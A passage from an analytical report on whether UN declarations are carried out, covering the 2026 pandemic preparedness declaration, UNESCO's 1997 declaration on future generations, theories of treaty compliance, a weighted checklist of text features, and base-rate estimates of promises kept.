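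Governments may also be preparing in the wrong way. In an article described by Health Policy Watch, Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues argue that some of the countries rated best prepared responded worst when a pandemic came. They blame inequality, which makes it harder for poor people to follow health advice, for example if staying at home means losing pay.

### From failed consensus to a vote

The Assembly decided in 2025 that leaders would approve a text "agreed in advance by consensus", but on the day of the meeting there was no such agreement. *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the American delegate objected to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to references to the unfinished annex of the Pandemic Agreement. The draft also called for universal access to sexual and reproductive health care,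 wording that the United States has opposed in other UN texts.

On 12 October, 153 members of the Assembly voted for the declaration and 3 voted against it. New Zealand and Paraguay abstained, and the other 35 members did not vote. Health declarations had lost consensus before, on HIV in 2021 and on chronic diseases in 2025. This move away from consensus matters for estimates based on older texts.

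The 153 votes overstate support for the declaration's contents. At the September meeting, the European Union complained that the text fell short of its goals and insisted that companies should share technology only voluntarily. India stressed that the declaration was non-binding and must not prejudge the talks on the annex. Italy had supported neither the Pandemic Agreement nor the amended health regulations, and repeated its concern that they gave WHO too much power. None of these governments voted against the declaration, presumably because accepting it required so little of them.

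### What the final text commits anyone to

The clearest commitment is to meet again to review progress during the Assembly's 83rd session, which runs from September 2028 to September 2029. The July draft of this clause gave the Secretary-General almost five years to report back, and a coalition of campaign groups called the Friends of the High-Level Meeting asked for three. Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting* reports that negotiators then shortened the interval to three years. Campaigners can evidently influence a date, at least when the change requires no spending.

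The declaration also contains few concrete, measurable or time-bound commitments, according to the Friends' statement in allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026). The Friends support the declaration and had lobbied for it, which makes the criticism more credible. Governments acknowledged a $15 billion annual gap in preparedness funding but, as in 2023, did not say who would fill it. The figure in the 2023 text was $10 billion, though the two may not measure the same thing.

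They also called for vaccines, tests and treatments to be available within 100 days of a new threat, a goal the G7 countries had taken up in 2021. Progress towards this goal can be checked only after a threat appears, unless governments also set targets for preparations, such as keeping factories ready or approving trial sites in advance. The Friends are still asking for measurable commitments of this kind. By the 2028–29 review, they want national plans in every country, reliable funding and the Pandemic Agreement in force.

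### Whether a binding agreement did better

The Pandemic Agreement makes it possible to compare a declaration with a treaty on the same subject. In December 2021, WHO's members decided to negotiate the agreement, and five years later it does not bind any of them.

The obstacle is an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return receive part of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would set aside about 20 per cent of their production for WHO to distribute in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Developing countries want firm guarantees of this. Critics accuse European governments of defending drug companies' preference for voluntary arrangements.

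Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. WHO (2026) reports that its members extended the deadline to May 2027, or to a special session in 2026 if they were ready sooner. Once governments adopt the annex, they can sign the Agreement, which then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The Agreement also promises a coordinating mechanism for funding, which does not exist yet.

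A slow start doesn't prove that a treaty will fail. The high seas treaty took about two and a half years from adoption to entry into force, and the Pandemic Agreement is only eighteen months old. But governments could sign the high seas treaty within three months of its adoption because its negotiators had already settled the hardest questions, whereas WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement and left its main bargain for later.

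The International Health Regulations give a longer record of what binding rules achieve. They are still the main binding framework for health emergencies, according to the United Nations' *Pandemic emergencies*. Amendments bind every country that doesn't reject them in time, so the 2024 changes took effect in September 2025 without waiting for ratifications. The United States rejected them. This opt-out rule seems to have mattered more for speed than the text's binding status.

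The version of the International Health Regulations that took effect in 2007 required every country bound by it to be able to detect, assess and report outbreaks by 2012. By late 2014, only 64 of the 196 countries had told WHO that they could. Many of the others lacked money and trained staff, and WHO had no power to penalise them. Compliance was no better than with the non-binding tuberculosis targets, although the two can't be compared exactly.

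Making pledges binding may still be worthwhile. It gives officials a legal argument when they ask for money, and it would let a country that shares samples insist on its share of the vaccines. But it also makes agreement harder to reach, because governments bargain over every word they may later have to honour. In the October declaration, governments stressed the need to finish the annex, and the European governments whose position has helped to delay it did not vote against that sentence.

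## A statement of principle: UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations

In November 1997, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. It is the closest precedent in subject for the 2024 Declaration on Future Generations, but unlike the health declarations, it contains almost nothing measurable. Governments probably had less at stake because the declaration was adopted by delegates at UNESCO's General Conference, which meets every two years, rather than at a summit of leaders. Later UN texts occasionally cite it, but there is little sign that any government has acted because of it.

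### From rights to responsibilities

The idea goes back to the French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau. Saruwatari Zavala's *Origen del concepto de generaciones futuras en el derecho internacional* says that three American academics drafted a bill of rights for future generations in the 1970s, on Cousteau's initiative. Its supporters presented it to the UN Secretary-General, but the General Assembly never adopted it and it became a petition. The Cousteau Society's *Right of future generations* reports nine million signatures and dates UNESCO's involvement to 1993.

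In February 1994, UNESCO sponsored a meeting of 32 specialists at the University of La Laguna in Tenerife. They wrote a declaration of the human rights of future generations, which included a ban on irreversible changes to the human genome and freedom from blame for the crimes of one's ancestors. When the text reached UNESCO's Executive Board, members asked whether such rights were legal or moral, and whether they belonged to individuals or groups. Some wanted to replace "rights" with "interests and needs". The Board settled on a text about the responsibilities of people alive now, and members suggested a declaration with moral force instead of a binding treaty.

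In the United Nations' *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013), Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon summarised serious philosophical objections to giving rights to future people. People who don't exist yet cannot possess anything, arguably including rights. Today's policies also affect who will be born, because they change who meets whom and when people have children. If a policy damages the climate, the people born afterwards can't easily complain that it made them worse off, since they would not have existed under another policy. One reply is that we can have duties without any particular person holding a matching right. Another is that the rights could belong to future generations as a group.

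The change of wording also mattered in practice. If future generations have rights, someone can go to court or to an ombudsman on their behalf, whereas governments with a responsibility largely judge for themselves whether they have met it.

A 1996 draft still provided for a body to help put the declaration into practice. All fifteen governments that had commented by April 1997 supported adopting a declaration, but their replies included reservations about the body. The final version does not provide for one.

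### What the twelve articles contain

| Article | Subject | Task for present generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Needs and interests | Safeguard those of future generations |
| 2 | Freedom of choice | Leave later people free to choose their political, economic and social systems |
| 3 | Humankind | Strive to ensure that it continues |
| 4 | Life on Earth | Use resources reasonably and keep technology from harming life |
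| 5 | Environment | Limit pollution and consider the long-term effects of major projects |
| 6 | Genome and biodiversity | Protect both |
| 7 | Culture | Preserve cultural heritage and pass it on |
| 8 | Common heritage | Avoid damaging it irreversibly |
| 9 | Peace | Spare future generations from war |
| 10 | Development and education | Use resources fairly and improve education |
| 11 | Non-discrimination | Avoid creating lasting discrimination |
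| 12 | Implementation | Promote the declaration |

The first eleven articles state principles, usually with the verb "should". The provision in article 5 on major projects is perhaps the closest to a checkable promise, since an assessor could look for laws that require a study of long-term effects. But many countries already required environmental studies before 1997.

The declaration gives human survival more attention than most UN texts do. *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) quotes the preamble's warning that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened". Under article 3, present generations should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", and under article 6, science and technology should not endanger the human species. But the declaration doesn't identify which hazards could end humanity or give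 anyone the job of reducing them.

Article 12 asks governments, the UN, campaign groups, companies and individuals to promote the declaration's ideals, especially through education and information. It singles out only UNESCO, which it asks to publicise the text widely and raise awareness of it. The declaration has no budget, deadline or review clause. UNESCO's members must report on what they do about its conventions and recommendations, but not about its declarations, so UNESCO has no regular record of what governments did in response to this one.

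### The High Commissioner who became a report

Before the Rio+20 conference of 2012, youth groups and other campaigners asked for a UN High Commissioner to represent future generations, a role the 1997 declaration did not provide for. The commissioner would have put long-term problems on the international agenda, issued early warnings and helped countries set up their own ombudspersons.

The first draft of the Rio+20 outcome, from January 2012, had governments "agree to further consider" creating such an office. Supporters complained in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *The Mandate of a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations* (2012) that this was too weak. But at talks in New York three weeks before the conference, the United States and the Group of 77 and China withheld their agreement to a high-level representative for future generations, according to Earth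 Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 May* (2012). The European Union, Liechtenstein, Mexico and Switzerland supported the post. Cost may have been one concern, since Canada warned at the same talks against new structures that would overlap with existing ones and need money.

Brazil, the host, then removed the proposed representative from the text in June, the campaigner Vincent (2012) reported. Leaders agreed only to consider the need for solidarity between generations, "including by inviting the Secretary-General to present a report". Mason and Scheeberger (2012), in *After Rio+20*, saw a "chink of light" in that clause because campaigners could use the report to press for a representative again.

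Ban delivered the report in August 2013 and set out four options:

| Option | What it would involve | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High Commissioner | Advocacy, research and advice on request | No such office exists |
| Special envoy | An advocate with a smaller office, reporting yearly to the Assembly | Guterres proposed one again in 2021; the appointment is on hold |
| Forum agenda item | Regular discussion at the High-Level Political Forum | Apparently never a standing item |
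| Coordination inside the UN | A common approach among the heads of UN organisations | Shared principles in 2023 |

Even the proposed High Commissioner would have had no field offices and no power to require reports from governments. Ban wrote only that member states "may wish to invite" the forum to consider the options at its 2014 meeting. This wording let governments ignore the proposal without having to refuse a request, and neither office was created.

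The UN carried out only the option that needed no new decision from governments. Nineteen UN bodies worked on eight common principles about future generations, and the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed them in May 2023, according to their board (CEB, 2024). By then Guterres had published *Our Common Agenda*, which probably did more than Ban's ten-year-old report to start this work.

The 2012 invitation led to a report, as did the leaders' request in the UN75 declaration. It also kept the idea of an envoy available, but the idea returned to negotiations only after eight more years and another invited report.

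### Where later texts cite the declaration

The UN principles of 2023 name the 1997 declaration as a forerunner, as the International Environment Forum records. The preamble of UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change* (2017) also mentions it. In his 2013 report, Ban cited about thirty treaties and declarations that refer to future generations, and gave the 1997 declaration one sentence. He noted that most of these references are in preambles, and that no binding treaty specifically commits states to protecting future generations.

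These citations show that the drafters knew the declaration, but not that it changed what they wrote. Any such effect is doubtful in both later texts, because UNESCO's members were citing their own earlier work in 2017 and UNESCO helped lead the group that wrote the 2023 principles.

The 2024 Declaration on Future Generations appears not to name the 1997 text, although it uses the same phrase, "needs and interests". The shared wording is weak evidence of influence, because "needs" was already standard UN language. In 1987 a UN commission had defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs.

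Some lawyers have since returned to the language of rights that UNESCO's members avoided. In February 2023, 58 experts adopted the 36 Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, according to FLAC's *Signatories Adopt the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*. Liebenberg, Khalfan and the other drafters rely on existing human rights law, which they read as having no time limit. The Principles have no more legal force than the La Laguna text of 1994, because governments did not negotiate or adopt them. Supporters hope that judges and officials will use them anyway. One of those involved, who had an interest in the Principles being influential, told Maastricht University that they had visibly inspired the first draft of the 2024 Declaration.

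### Whether the declaration lapsed or worked slowly

On one reading, a statement of principle lapses unless someone has the money and a deadline to act on it. Comparing the declaration on future generations with another from the same UNESCO conference gives this reading some support. On 11 November 1997, a day before adopting the text on future generations, delegates adopted a declaration on the human genome. UNESCO already had a bioethics committee to follow up on the genome declaration. The General Assembly adopted that declaration a year later, and UNESCO's members adopted further declarations on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in 2005. The declaration on future generations had no such committee and no comparable series of later declarations.

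The comparison is imperfect, because genetics was moving fast in 1997 and doctors and researchers wanted rules for it. But the High Commissioner proposal fits the same reading, since campaigners were still asking for a first UN office for future generations fifteen years after the declaration. According to an article on the Maastricht Principles published by Global Policy Forum, the UN had also paid relatively little attention to future generations' human rights.

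Ban's report shows that making a body responsible for future generations is not always enough. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 that could delay legislation by asking for time to study it, then disbanded it in 2007. Hungary created a commissioner in 2008 who could demand information and enter property, and merged the post into a broader office in 2012. Finland's parliamentary committee for the future, which mostly gives advice, has survived since 1993. These few cases suggest that politicians may tolerate such bodies more easily when the bodies have little power, although Wales gave its commissioner a firmer legal basis in 2015.

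The other reading is that these texts supply ideas and language that lawmakers and judges take up decades later. A survey cited by Hale and colleagues found that 81 of 196 national constitutions mentioned future generations by 2021, up from a handful. Courts long made little use of these provisions, but lawsuits relying on them have recently risen sharply, according to *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*. Similarly, Bertram (2022), in *‘For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow’*, describes how fairness between generations spread through treaties and constitutions for five decades but stayed mostly marginal until climate cases gave it new importance.

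The idea has therefore gained support, but little of that support can be attributed to the 1997 declaration. The Philippine Supreme Court accepted a case on behalf of unborn generations in 1993, and several of the best-known treaties that mention them date from 1992. No leading judgment seems to rest on the declaration. The spread of constitutional clauses shows that more governments came to accept the principle, but it doesn't show whether the declaration influenced them.

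A principle can take decades to have much effect, as one did in Germany. In 1994 parliament added a clause to the constitution on the state's responsibility towards future generations. The clause's most important use came more than 26 years later, in March 2021, when the Constitutional Court relied on it to rule that the government's climate law put too much of the burden of cutting emissions on the years after 2030. Parliament tightened the law within months. But unlike the UNESCO declaration, the clause was binding, and Germany had a court that could enforce it.

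## Which features of a text go with follow-through

The German clause had legal force, a court to apply it and, by 2021, campaigners willing to sue. UN summit declarations have no legal force, but their texts differ in ways that could affect whether governments carry them out. Some name an official and a date, while others leave governments free to decide what to do and when.

Anyone who uses the record of older promises to estimate whether a new one will be kept should adjust for features like these, but usually only slightly. Most of the statistical evidence comes from treaties, so it applies only partly to declarations. There is also rather little evidence that the features drafters can add most easily, such as another round of reports, go with follow-through.

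### Three theories of compliance

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international commitments on three scales. Obligation is how far international law binds states to the commitment. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require. Delegation is how much authority outsiders have to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. A text can rate high on some scales and low on others, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which rates high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The G7 rates low on all three.

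Summit declarations are all near the bottom of the obligation scale, so obligation can't explain why some are carried out more fully than others. Precision is not enough to ensure follow-through. Abbott and colleagues rate Agenda 21, the 1992 action plan, as highly precise, with moderate delegation to the UN Commission on Sustainable Development. By 2012, few governments still defended that commission.

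Governments often choose vague wording because it is easier to agree on and leaves them more freedom if circumstances change. When a vague promise fails, the cause may therefore be the disagreement that made it vague, which better drafting would not have resolved.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were more optimistic about governments' intentions. In *On compliance* (1993), they argued that states very often break treaties without having decided to. The rule may be ambiguous, the state may lack the staff or money, or the social changes the treaty requires may take longer than expected. The remedies are then clearer rules, practical help and more openness rather than punishment. They treated states' tendency to comply as a useful assumption rather than a finding, because they thought nobody could measure the overall level of compliance.

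Their account fits the many countries that lacked the money and staff to meet the 2012 deadline in the International Health Regulations. It fits unpaid UN dues less well, since the United States can afford to pay.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom offered a less comfortable explanation for good compliance, which matters a great deal for anyone keeping score.

### How a high compliance rate can mislead

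Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argued that states mostly choose treaties that require little of them. The paper compares them to school orchestras that rehearse less after a budget cut and switch to easier pieces. Someone who counts only wrong notes will conclude that rehearsals don't matter.

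The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a simple model, two countries with high tariffs both gain if both cut them, but each does even better by cheating while the other complies. The temptation to cheat grows with the size of the cut, so a deeper agreement needs a threat of longer punishment. In the paper's example, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent.

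Historical evidence broadly supports the view that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, in line with their existing plans. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and Downs and colleagues describe widespread cheating on it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it harder for an offender to block penalties. Depth and enforcement are strongly correlated (0.74) in one set of environmental agreements, although this doesn't show that one causes the other.

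An example shows how this affects a score. Suppose ten governments each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and each would cut this to 90 tonnes by the deadline without any promise. Those that break their promise still cut to 90 tonnes.

| | Shallow promise | Deep promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised level for each government | 88 tonnes | 70 tonnes |
| Governments that keep it | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
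| Compliance rate | 90% | 30% |
| Extra cut by each government that complies | 2 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Total extra cut | 18 tonnes | 60 tonnes |

The deep promise has a third of the compliance rate but more than three times the effect. If governments had promised to reach 92 tonnes, all ten would have complied, but the promise would have had no effect.

Naive scoring therefore ranks the shallow promise above the deep one, although the deep one did more good. It also misleads forecasters, because a 90 per cent record on shallow promises is very weak evidence that the next deep one will be kept. Comparing each target with the trend at the time partly corrects these errors. By that test, the 2011 target for HIV treatment, which governments met, was fairly shallow, while the target of halving sexual transmission, which they missed, was much deeper.

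The argument has limits, because we can only estimate what governments would have done without an agreement, and the tariff model depends on a temptation to cheat that is weak when governments set up a UN office. A shallow agreement can also become deeper. Downs and colleagues cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol mainly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, but governments later extended it to an almost complete phase-out.

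High compliance may also do no good when the rule is too weak. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Precise wording, a named actor and a deadline

**Precise wording** tells officials what to do and lets outsiders see whether they did it. The largest body of research on non-binding summit promises comes from the University of Toronto group that scores the G7 and G20, and its long-run average compliance scores for both are above 70 per cent. But on the group's percentage scale, members that had only made a start on every promise would get 50 per cent. Because its analysts leave out vague sentences, the averages also can't show whether precise promises do better than vague ones.

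The 2018 tuberculosis declaration is a clear counter-example, because it set exact targets and most were missed. Their precision made the failure visible but didn't prevent it. A forecaster should probably treat precise wording as a reason to trust later assessments of whether a pledge was met, but only as a slight reason to expect that it will be.

**A named actor** matters more, if that actor can finish the job alone. Governments that share a promise can each wait for the others to act, but if the promise is assigned to the Secretary-General, the General Assembly knows whom to ask about it. The best evidence is the 2005 summit, where most of the kept promises did not depend on national parliaments. The sample is too small for a reliable success rate, but the UN75 request for a report fits the same pattern.

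The abandoned review of old mandates is a counter-example, because it stalled after Kofi Annan had done his part. Asking who has to act last is therefore more useful than asking who has to act first.

**A deadline** gives supporters a date by which reluctant governments have to take a position. The best evidence that this helps is the 2015 decision to develop a high seas treaty, though the terrorism convention, still unfinished, is a counter-example. Deadlines seem to help when a body has to make a decision that most of its members can accept. They do not settle disputes about substance, and they help much less with achieving results such as restored fish stocks.

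### Money and a standing secretariat

If Chayes and Chayes are right that many states fail to carry out their commitments because they lack capacity, money should help a great deal. The growth of the UN human rights office after 2005 and the expansion of HIV treatment both fit this. But governments also fund things they already care about, so some of this success would have come anyway.

Approved money can arrive late, as it did at the Peacebuilding Fund, and an estimate of need, like those in the tuberculosis declarations, is even weaker evidence that money will come. A sum in a declaration should count heavily as a sign of follow-through only when the text or a later budget decision names who will pay, and when that payer has recently been paying.

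A standing secretariat keeps records, prepares meetings and reminds governments of what they agreed. This probably helps a body survive, but there is little evidence that it changes what governments do. The Peacebuilding Commission has a support office but little influence. Governments regularly submit national reviews to the High-Level Political Forum, which has no secretariat of its own.

### Reports, reviewers and rankings

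The most careful study of reporting concerns the Convention against Torture, a binding treaty whose members are supposed to report every four years. Creamer and Simmons followed 154 member states from 1988 to 2014 in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). They compared each state's reporting history with a score for its protection of people from torture, killing and similar abuses two years later. Willing and capable governments are more likely to report, so Creamer and Simmons weighted each observation based on how likely the state was to undergo review, which they estimated from its wealth, institutions and past record.

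A single review had an effect barely distinguishable from zero, but each additional review in a country's history went with an improvement of about 0.24 points. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.27 points between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the police and army. Creamer and Simmons call the gains modest. The result would no longer be statistically significant if the states that reported already scored about 0.1 points higher for reasons the study did not capture, which is quite possible.

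They think that reports work mainly by giving people within the country material they can use. Local groups send in rival accounts, newspapers cover the hearings and legislators quote the recommendations. This requires some freedom for civil society groups, so the effect should be weaker in stable autocracies. In *The Proof is in the Process*, they add that officials may learn from the process, come to accept its standards, or help to develop the law.

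This is better evidence for outside review than for self-reporting alone, because the torture convention has a committee of independent experts that questions each government and publishes recommendations. The High-Level Political Forum has no such committee. Even under the convention, 25 of 162 members had never submitted a first report by the end of 2017, and another 37 were late with a later one.

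Pandemic preparedness has the same weakness. Experts have long doubted countries' assessments of their own readiness, and the outside evaluations meant to correct them are voluntary and still not widely used. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary, recommends combining states' own reports with independent review.

Review by other governments also depends on who the reviewers are, as Meyerrose and Nooruddin's work on backsliding democracies in the Human Rights Council suggests. Even when UN expert committees rule on complaints from individuals, governments comply about a third of the time, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*.

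Public rankings can put more pressure on governments than reports do. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studied the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. The Bank had published the underlying data since 2001 but began ranking countries only later. Governments reformed their business rules faster once the rankings were public, and some set up special offices to improve their position. In a separate experiment, professional investors judged opportunities differently when they saw a country's rank.

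Investors gave governments a reason to care about this ranking, but few UN promises have an audience with similar power. A ranking can also reward the wrong behaviour. The Bank ended this ranking in 2021 after an investigation into data irregularities.

### Review clauses

A review clause brings a promise back to governments' attention, even if the leaders who made it have left office. It reliably leads to a meeting, but governments often agree on a new text there instead of taking new action.

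In a laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, reviewing voluntary pledges changed how much players promised, but often not how much they contributed. *Beyond Pledge and Review*, which describes the experiment, reports that research is divided on whether the Paris Agreement's reviews will do better.

The 2023 tuberculosis meeting looks much like the experiment, because leaders raised the targets but not the funding. The reviews of the Peacebuilding Commission and of the Human Rights Council's status also changed little. A review clause is more useful when the review meeting has to make a specific decision, as the General Assembly did on the high seas treaty.

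### People who want the promise kept

Pledges need someone to keep following up on them. Without that, they may change little, as happened with a voluntary World Health Organization code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews with informed people in four high-income countries, held eleven months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had led to no significant change in policy. The researchers explain this partly by a framework in which agreements work only if they have incentives that suit the participants, institutions that encourage compliance, and well-resourced groups that push for action.

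Interviews in four countries can't establish how much each condition matters, but the high seas treaty fits the framework, because governments and campaigners pressed for it for more than a decade. The proposed High Commissioner for Future Generations is the counter-example, since campaigners wanted the post but could not persuade reluctant governments to accept it. Support from campaigners alone deserves only moderate weight, and more when they have allies in the ministries that would have to act or pay.

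### Whether legal force matters

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They combined the results of the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit overall.

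*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) compares four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, and larger negotiating groups seemed to produce weaker results. Both findings are discouraging for texts that 193 states negotiate by consensus.

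These results shouldn't be taken too literally. The team converted very different outcomes into a common statistic that partly reflects sample size, so that statistic doesn't directly measure how much good a treaty did. Studies that found no measurable benefit may have been too weak to detect one. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, but nearly every country has joined it, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

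The subjects also differ in difficulty. In trade, a government that breaks its word can lose concessions from its partners, but a country gains no similar leverage over others by treating its own citizens well. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* uses this contrast to explain why trade agreements have stronger enforcement. The review *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* distinguishes problems on which governments' interests coincide from those on which they conflict. Some of the apparent success of enforcement may therefore be due to the kinds of problem on which governments were willing to accept it.

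The timing of treaty effects is most relevant to declarations. Effects were largest when researchers measured them starting from a treaty's signing, much smaller starting from ratification, and absent starting from entry into force. If legal duty were the main cause, we would expect the reverse. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may themselves influence governments. Negotiating and adopting a declaration could do the same. But governments that sign a treaty may change their laws in advance because they expect it to bind them later, and a declaration creates no such expectation.

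Legal force alone therefore seems to deserve little weight, and the records of the binding health regulations and of UN dues support this. It matters more when someone can enforce it, such as a court or a trading partner that can retaliate, but declarations give no one that kind of power over governments.

### A checklist

The weights below are judgements based on the cases and studies, not statistical estimates. "Heavy" means the answer should clearly change an estimate, and "light" means it should do little more than break a tie.

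| Question | Weight | How to read the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far does the promise go beyond what governments were already doing? | Heavy | A deeper promise is less likely to be kept but would achieve more |
| Who has to act last, and can they act alone? | Heavy | The UN's own organs are a good sign; many parliaments are a bad one |
| Is there an identified payer who is actually paying? | Heavy | An estimate of need does not count |
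| Can anyone impose a cost for failure? | Heavy, but rarely present | Look for lost money, trade or membership |
| Does a group with influence over the decision want it kept? | Medium | Allies in finance ministries count for more than campaigners alone |
| Will independent reviewers return repeatedly? | Medium | Expect modest gains, mainly where people can criticise their government |
| Is there a deadline for a specific decision? | Medium | Much weaker for outcomes that governments don't control |
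| Is the wording precise? | Light | It mainly makes the result easier to check |
| Do states report on themselves? | Light | Expect better information before better policy |
| Is there a standing secretariat? | Light | It helps a body to keep operating |
| Is there a review clause? | Light | Expect a meeting, and possibly a larger promise |
| Is the text legally binding? | Light on its own | Ask who could enforce it |

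These features tend to occur together, because governments that already want something done are more likely to give it money, a date and a responsible official. Treating each feature as separate evidence that a pledge will be carried out would count the same willingness three times.

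## Turning the record into a probability

A checklist of features can only adjust an estimate, so a forecaster needs a number to start from. The usual method is to find similar past promises, called the reference class, and calculate the share that were kept to a stated level, called the base rate. For most kinds of UN promise, the reference class has only about half a dozen cases, so the base rate is rough.

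### The combined count

The table covers 43 promises: 17 from the 2005 summit, seven from the Millennium Development Goals, five from Rio+20, two from UN75 and 12 from the health declarations. It omits promises that are not yet due and the 2006 pledge on HIV treatment, which repeated one from 2005. It also omits the two HIV targets for 2025, because the latest figures given above are for 2024. Every number in the table, and every percentage calculated from it, comes from this report's own coding of the cases above and is not a published statistic.

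| Kind of promise | Formal act | Operation | Effect at least likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create or replace a body | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Provide money | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Report, review or meet | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Negotiate a treaty | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Reach a number by a date | Not needed | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Amend the Charter | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
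| Uphold a principle or adopt national plans | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **Total** | **18 of 24 (75%)** | **19 of 43 (44%)** | **5 of 43 (12%)** |

Part of the fall from 75 to 44 per cent comes from a change in which promises are counted. Numerical targets need no formal act, so they are counted only at the second level. Of the 24 promises that did need a formal act, 15 reached operation, or 63 per cent. The 44 per cent also depends on how borderline cases are coded. Six promises were partly kept, and coding them all as passes would raise the figure to 58 per cent.

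The last column is a minimum. A zero there means nobody has shown that the promise probably made a difference, but it may still have made one. The target on child deaths, for example, may have saved many lives.

### A worked example

To estimate the probability that a promised UN body will be created, we use the six bodies in the first row as the reference class: the Peacebuilding Commission, the Human Rights Council, the ethics office, the early-warning system for natural hazards, the High-Level Political Forum and the working group that wrote the Sustainable Development Goals. All but the early-warning system had a clear founding act.

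If *k* of *n* promises were kept, the simple estimate is *k/n*, here 5/6 or 83 per cent. This is overconfident with so few cases, and it would give 100 per cent for a class with no failures. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (*k*+1)/(*n*+2), here 6/8 or 75 per cent. With 50 successes in 60 cases, the correction would only lower the estimate from 83 to 82 per cent.

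| Level | Kept | *k/n* | (*k*+1)/(*n*+2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal act | 5 of 6 | 83% | 75% |
| Operation | 5 of 6 | 83% | 75% |
| Effect at least likely | 1 of 6 | 17% | 25% |

Only the working group is likely to have had an effect, as its goals now shape much of the UN's development work. A more generous coder could also count the Peacebuilding Commission and the Human Rights Council, whose effects are disputed, and get 3 of 6, or 50 per cent. On either coding, a new body is much more likely to be created than to make a demonstrable difference.

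The correction assumes that, before we looked at any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. On that assumption, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true rate for creating bodies lies between about 48 and 95 per cent. The assumption is poor when we already know a lot. For Charter amendments, where 0 of 3 pledges succeeded, the correction gives an estimate of 20 per cent, which is surely too high because no amendment has taken effect since 1973.

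### How a base rate can mislead

**Famous successes come to mind first.** Someone who remembers the Human Rights Council, the Sustainable Development Goals and the high seas treaty will count three successes out of three. Officials' lists have the same bias. IISD (2026) reports that in April 2026 Guterres named several results of the Pact for the Future, including a scientific panel on AI, an expert group on measuring progress "beyond GDP" and a platform for borrower countries. These are real formal acts, but such a list leaves out the promises that stalled. Going through every checkable sentence of the declaration corrects this bias.

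The 43 promises are not a random sample, because they come from well-known declarations and nine of UN75's twelve commitments were too vague to include.

A forecaster can also choose the reference class that gives the answer they want. Suppose governments promise a sum for pandemic preparedness. Four of the six past money promises were kept, which gives 63 per cent after the correction. But three of those six needed only UN decisions and willing donors. The other three depended on many national budgets, and governments kept only one of them, which gives 40 per cent after the same correction. The second class is smaller but closer to the new case, so it probably deserves more weight. It helps to write down the rule for inclusion before counting, and to give both figures if they differ.

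The same problem arises with other people's scores. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) assessed 452 indicators for 40 of the Pact's 56 actions and found some progress on more than half. That is useful for monitoring, but it can't serve as a base rate for promises kept, because "some progress" is a much lower bar than operation.

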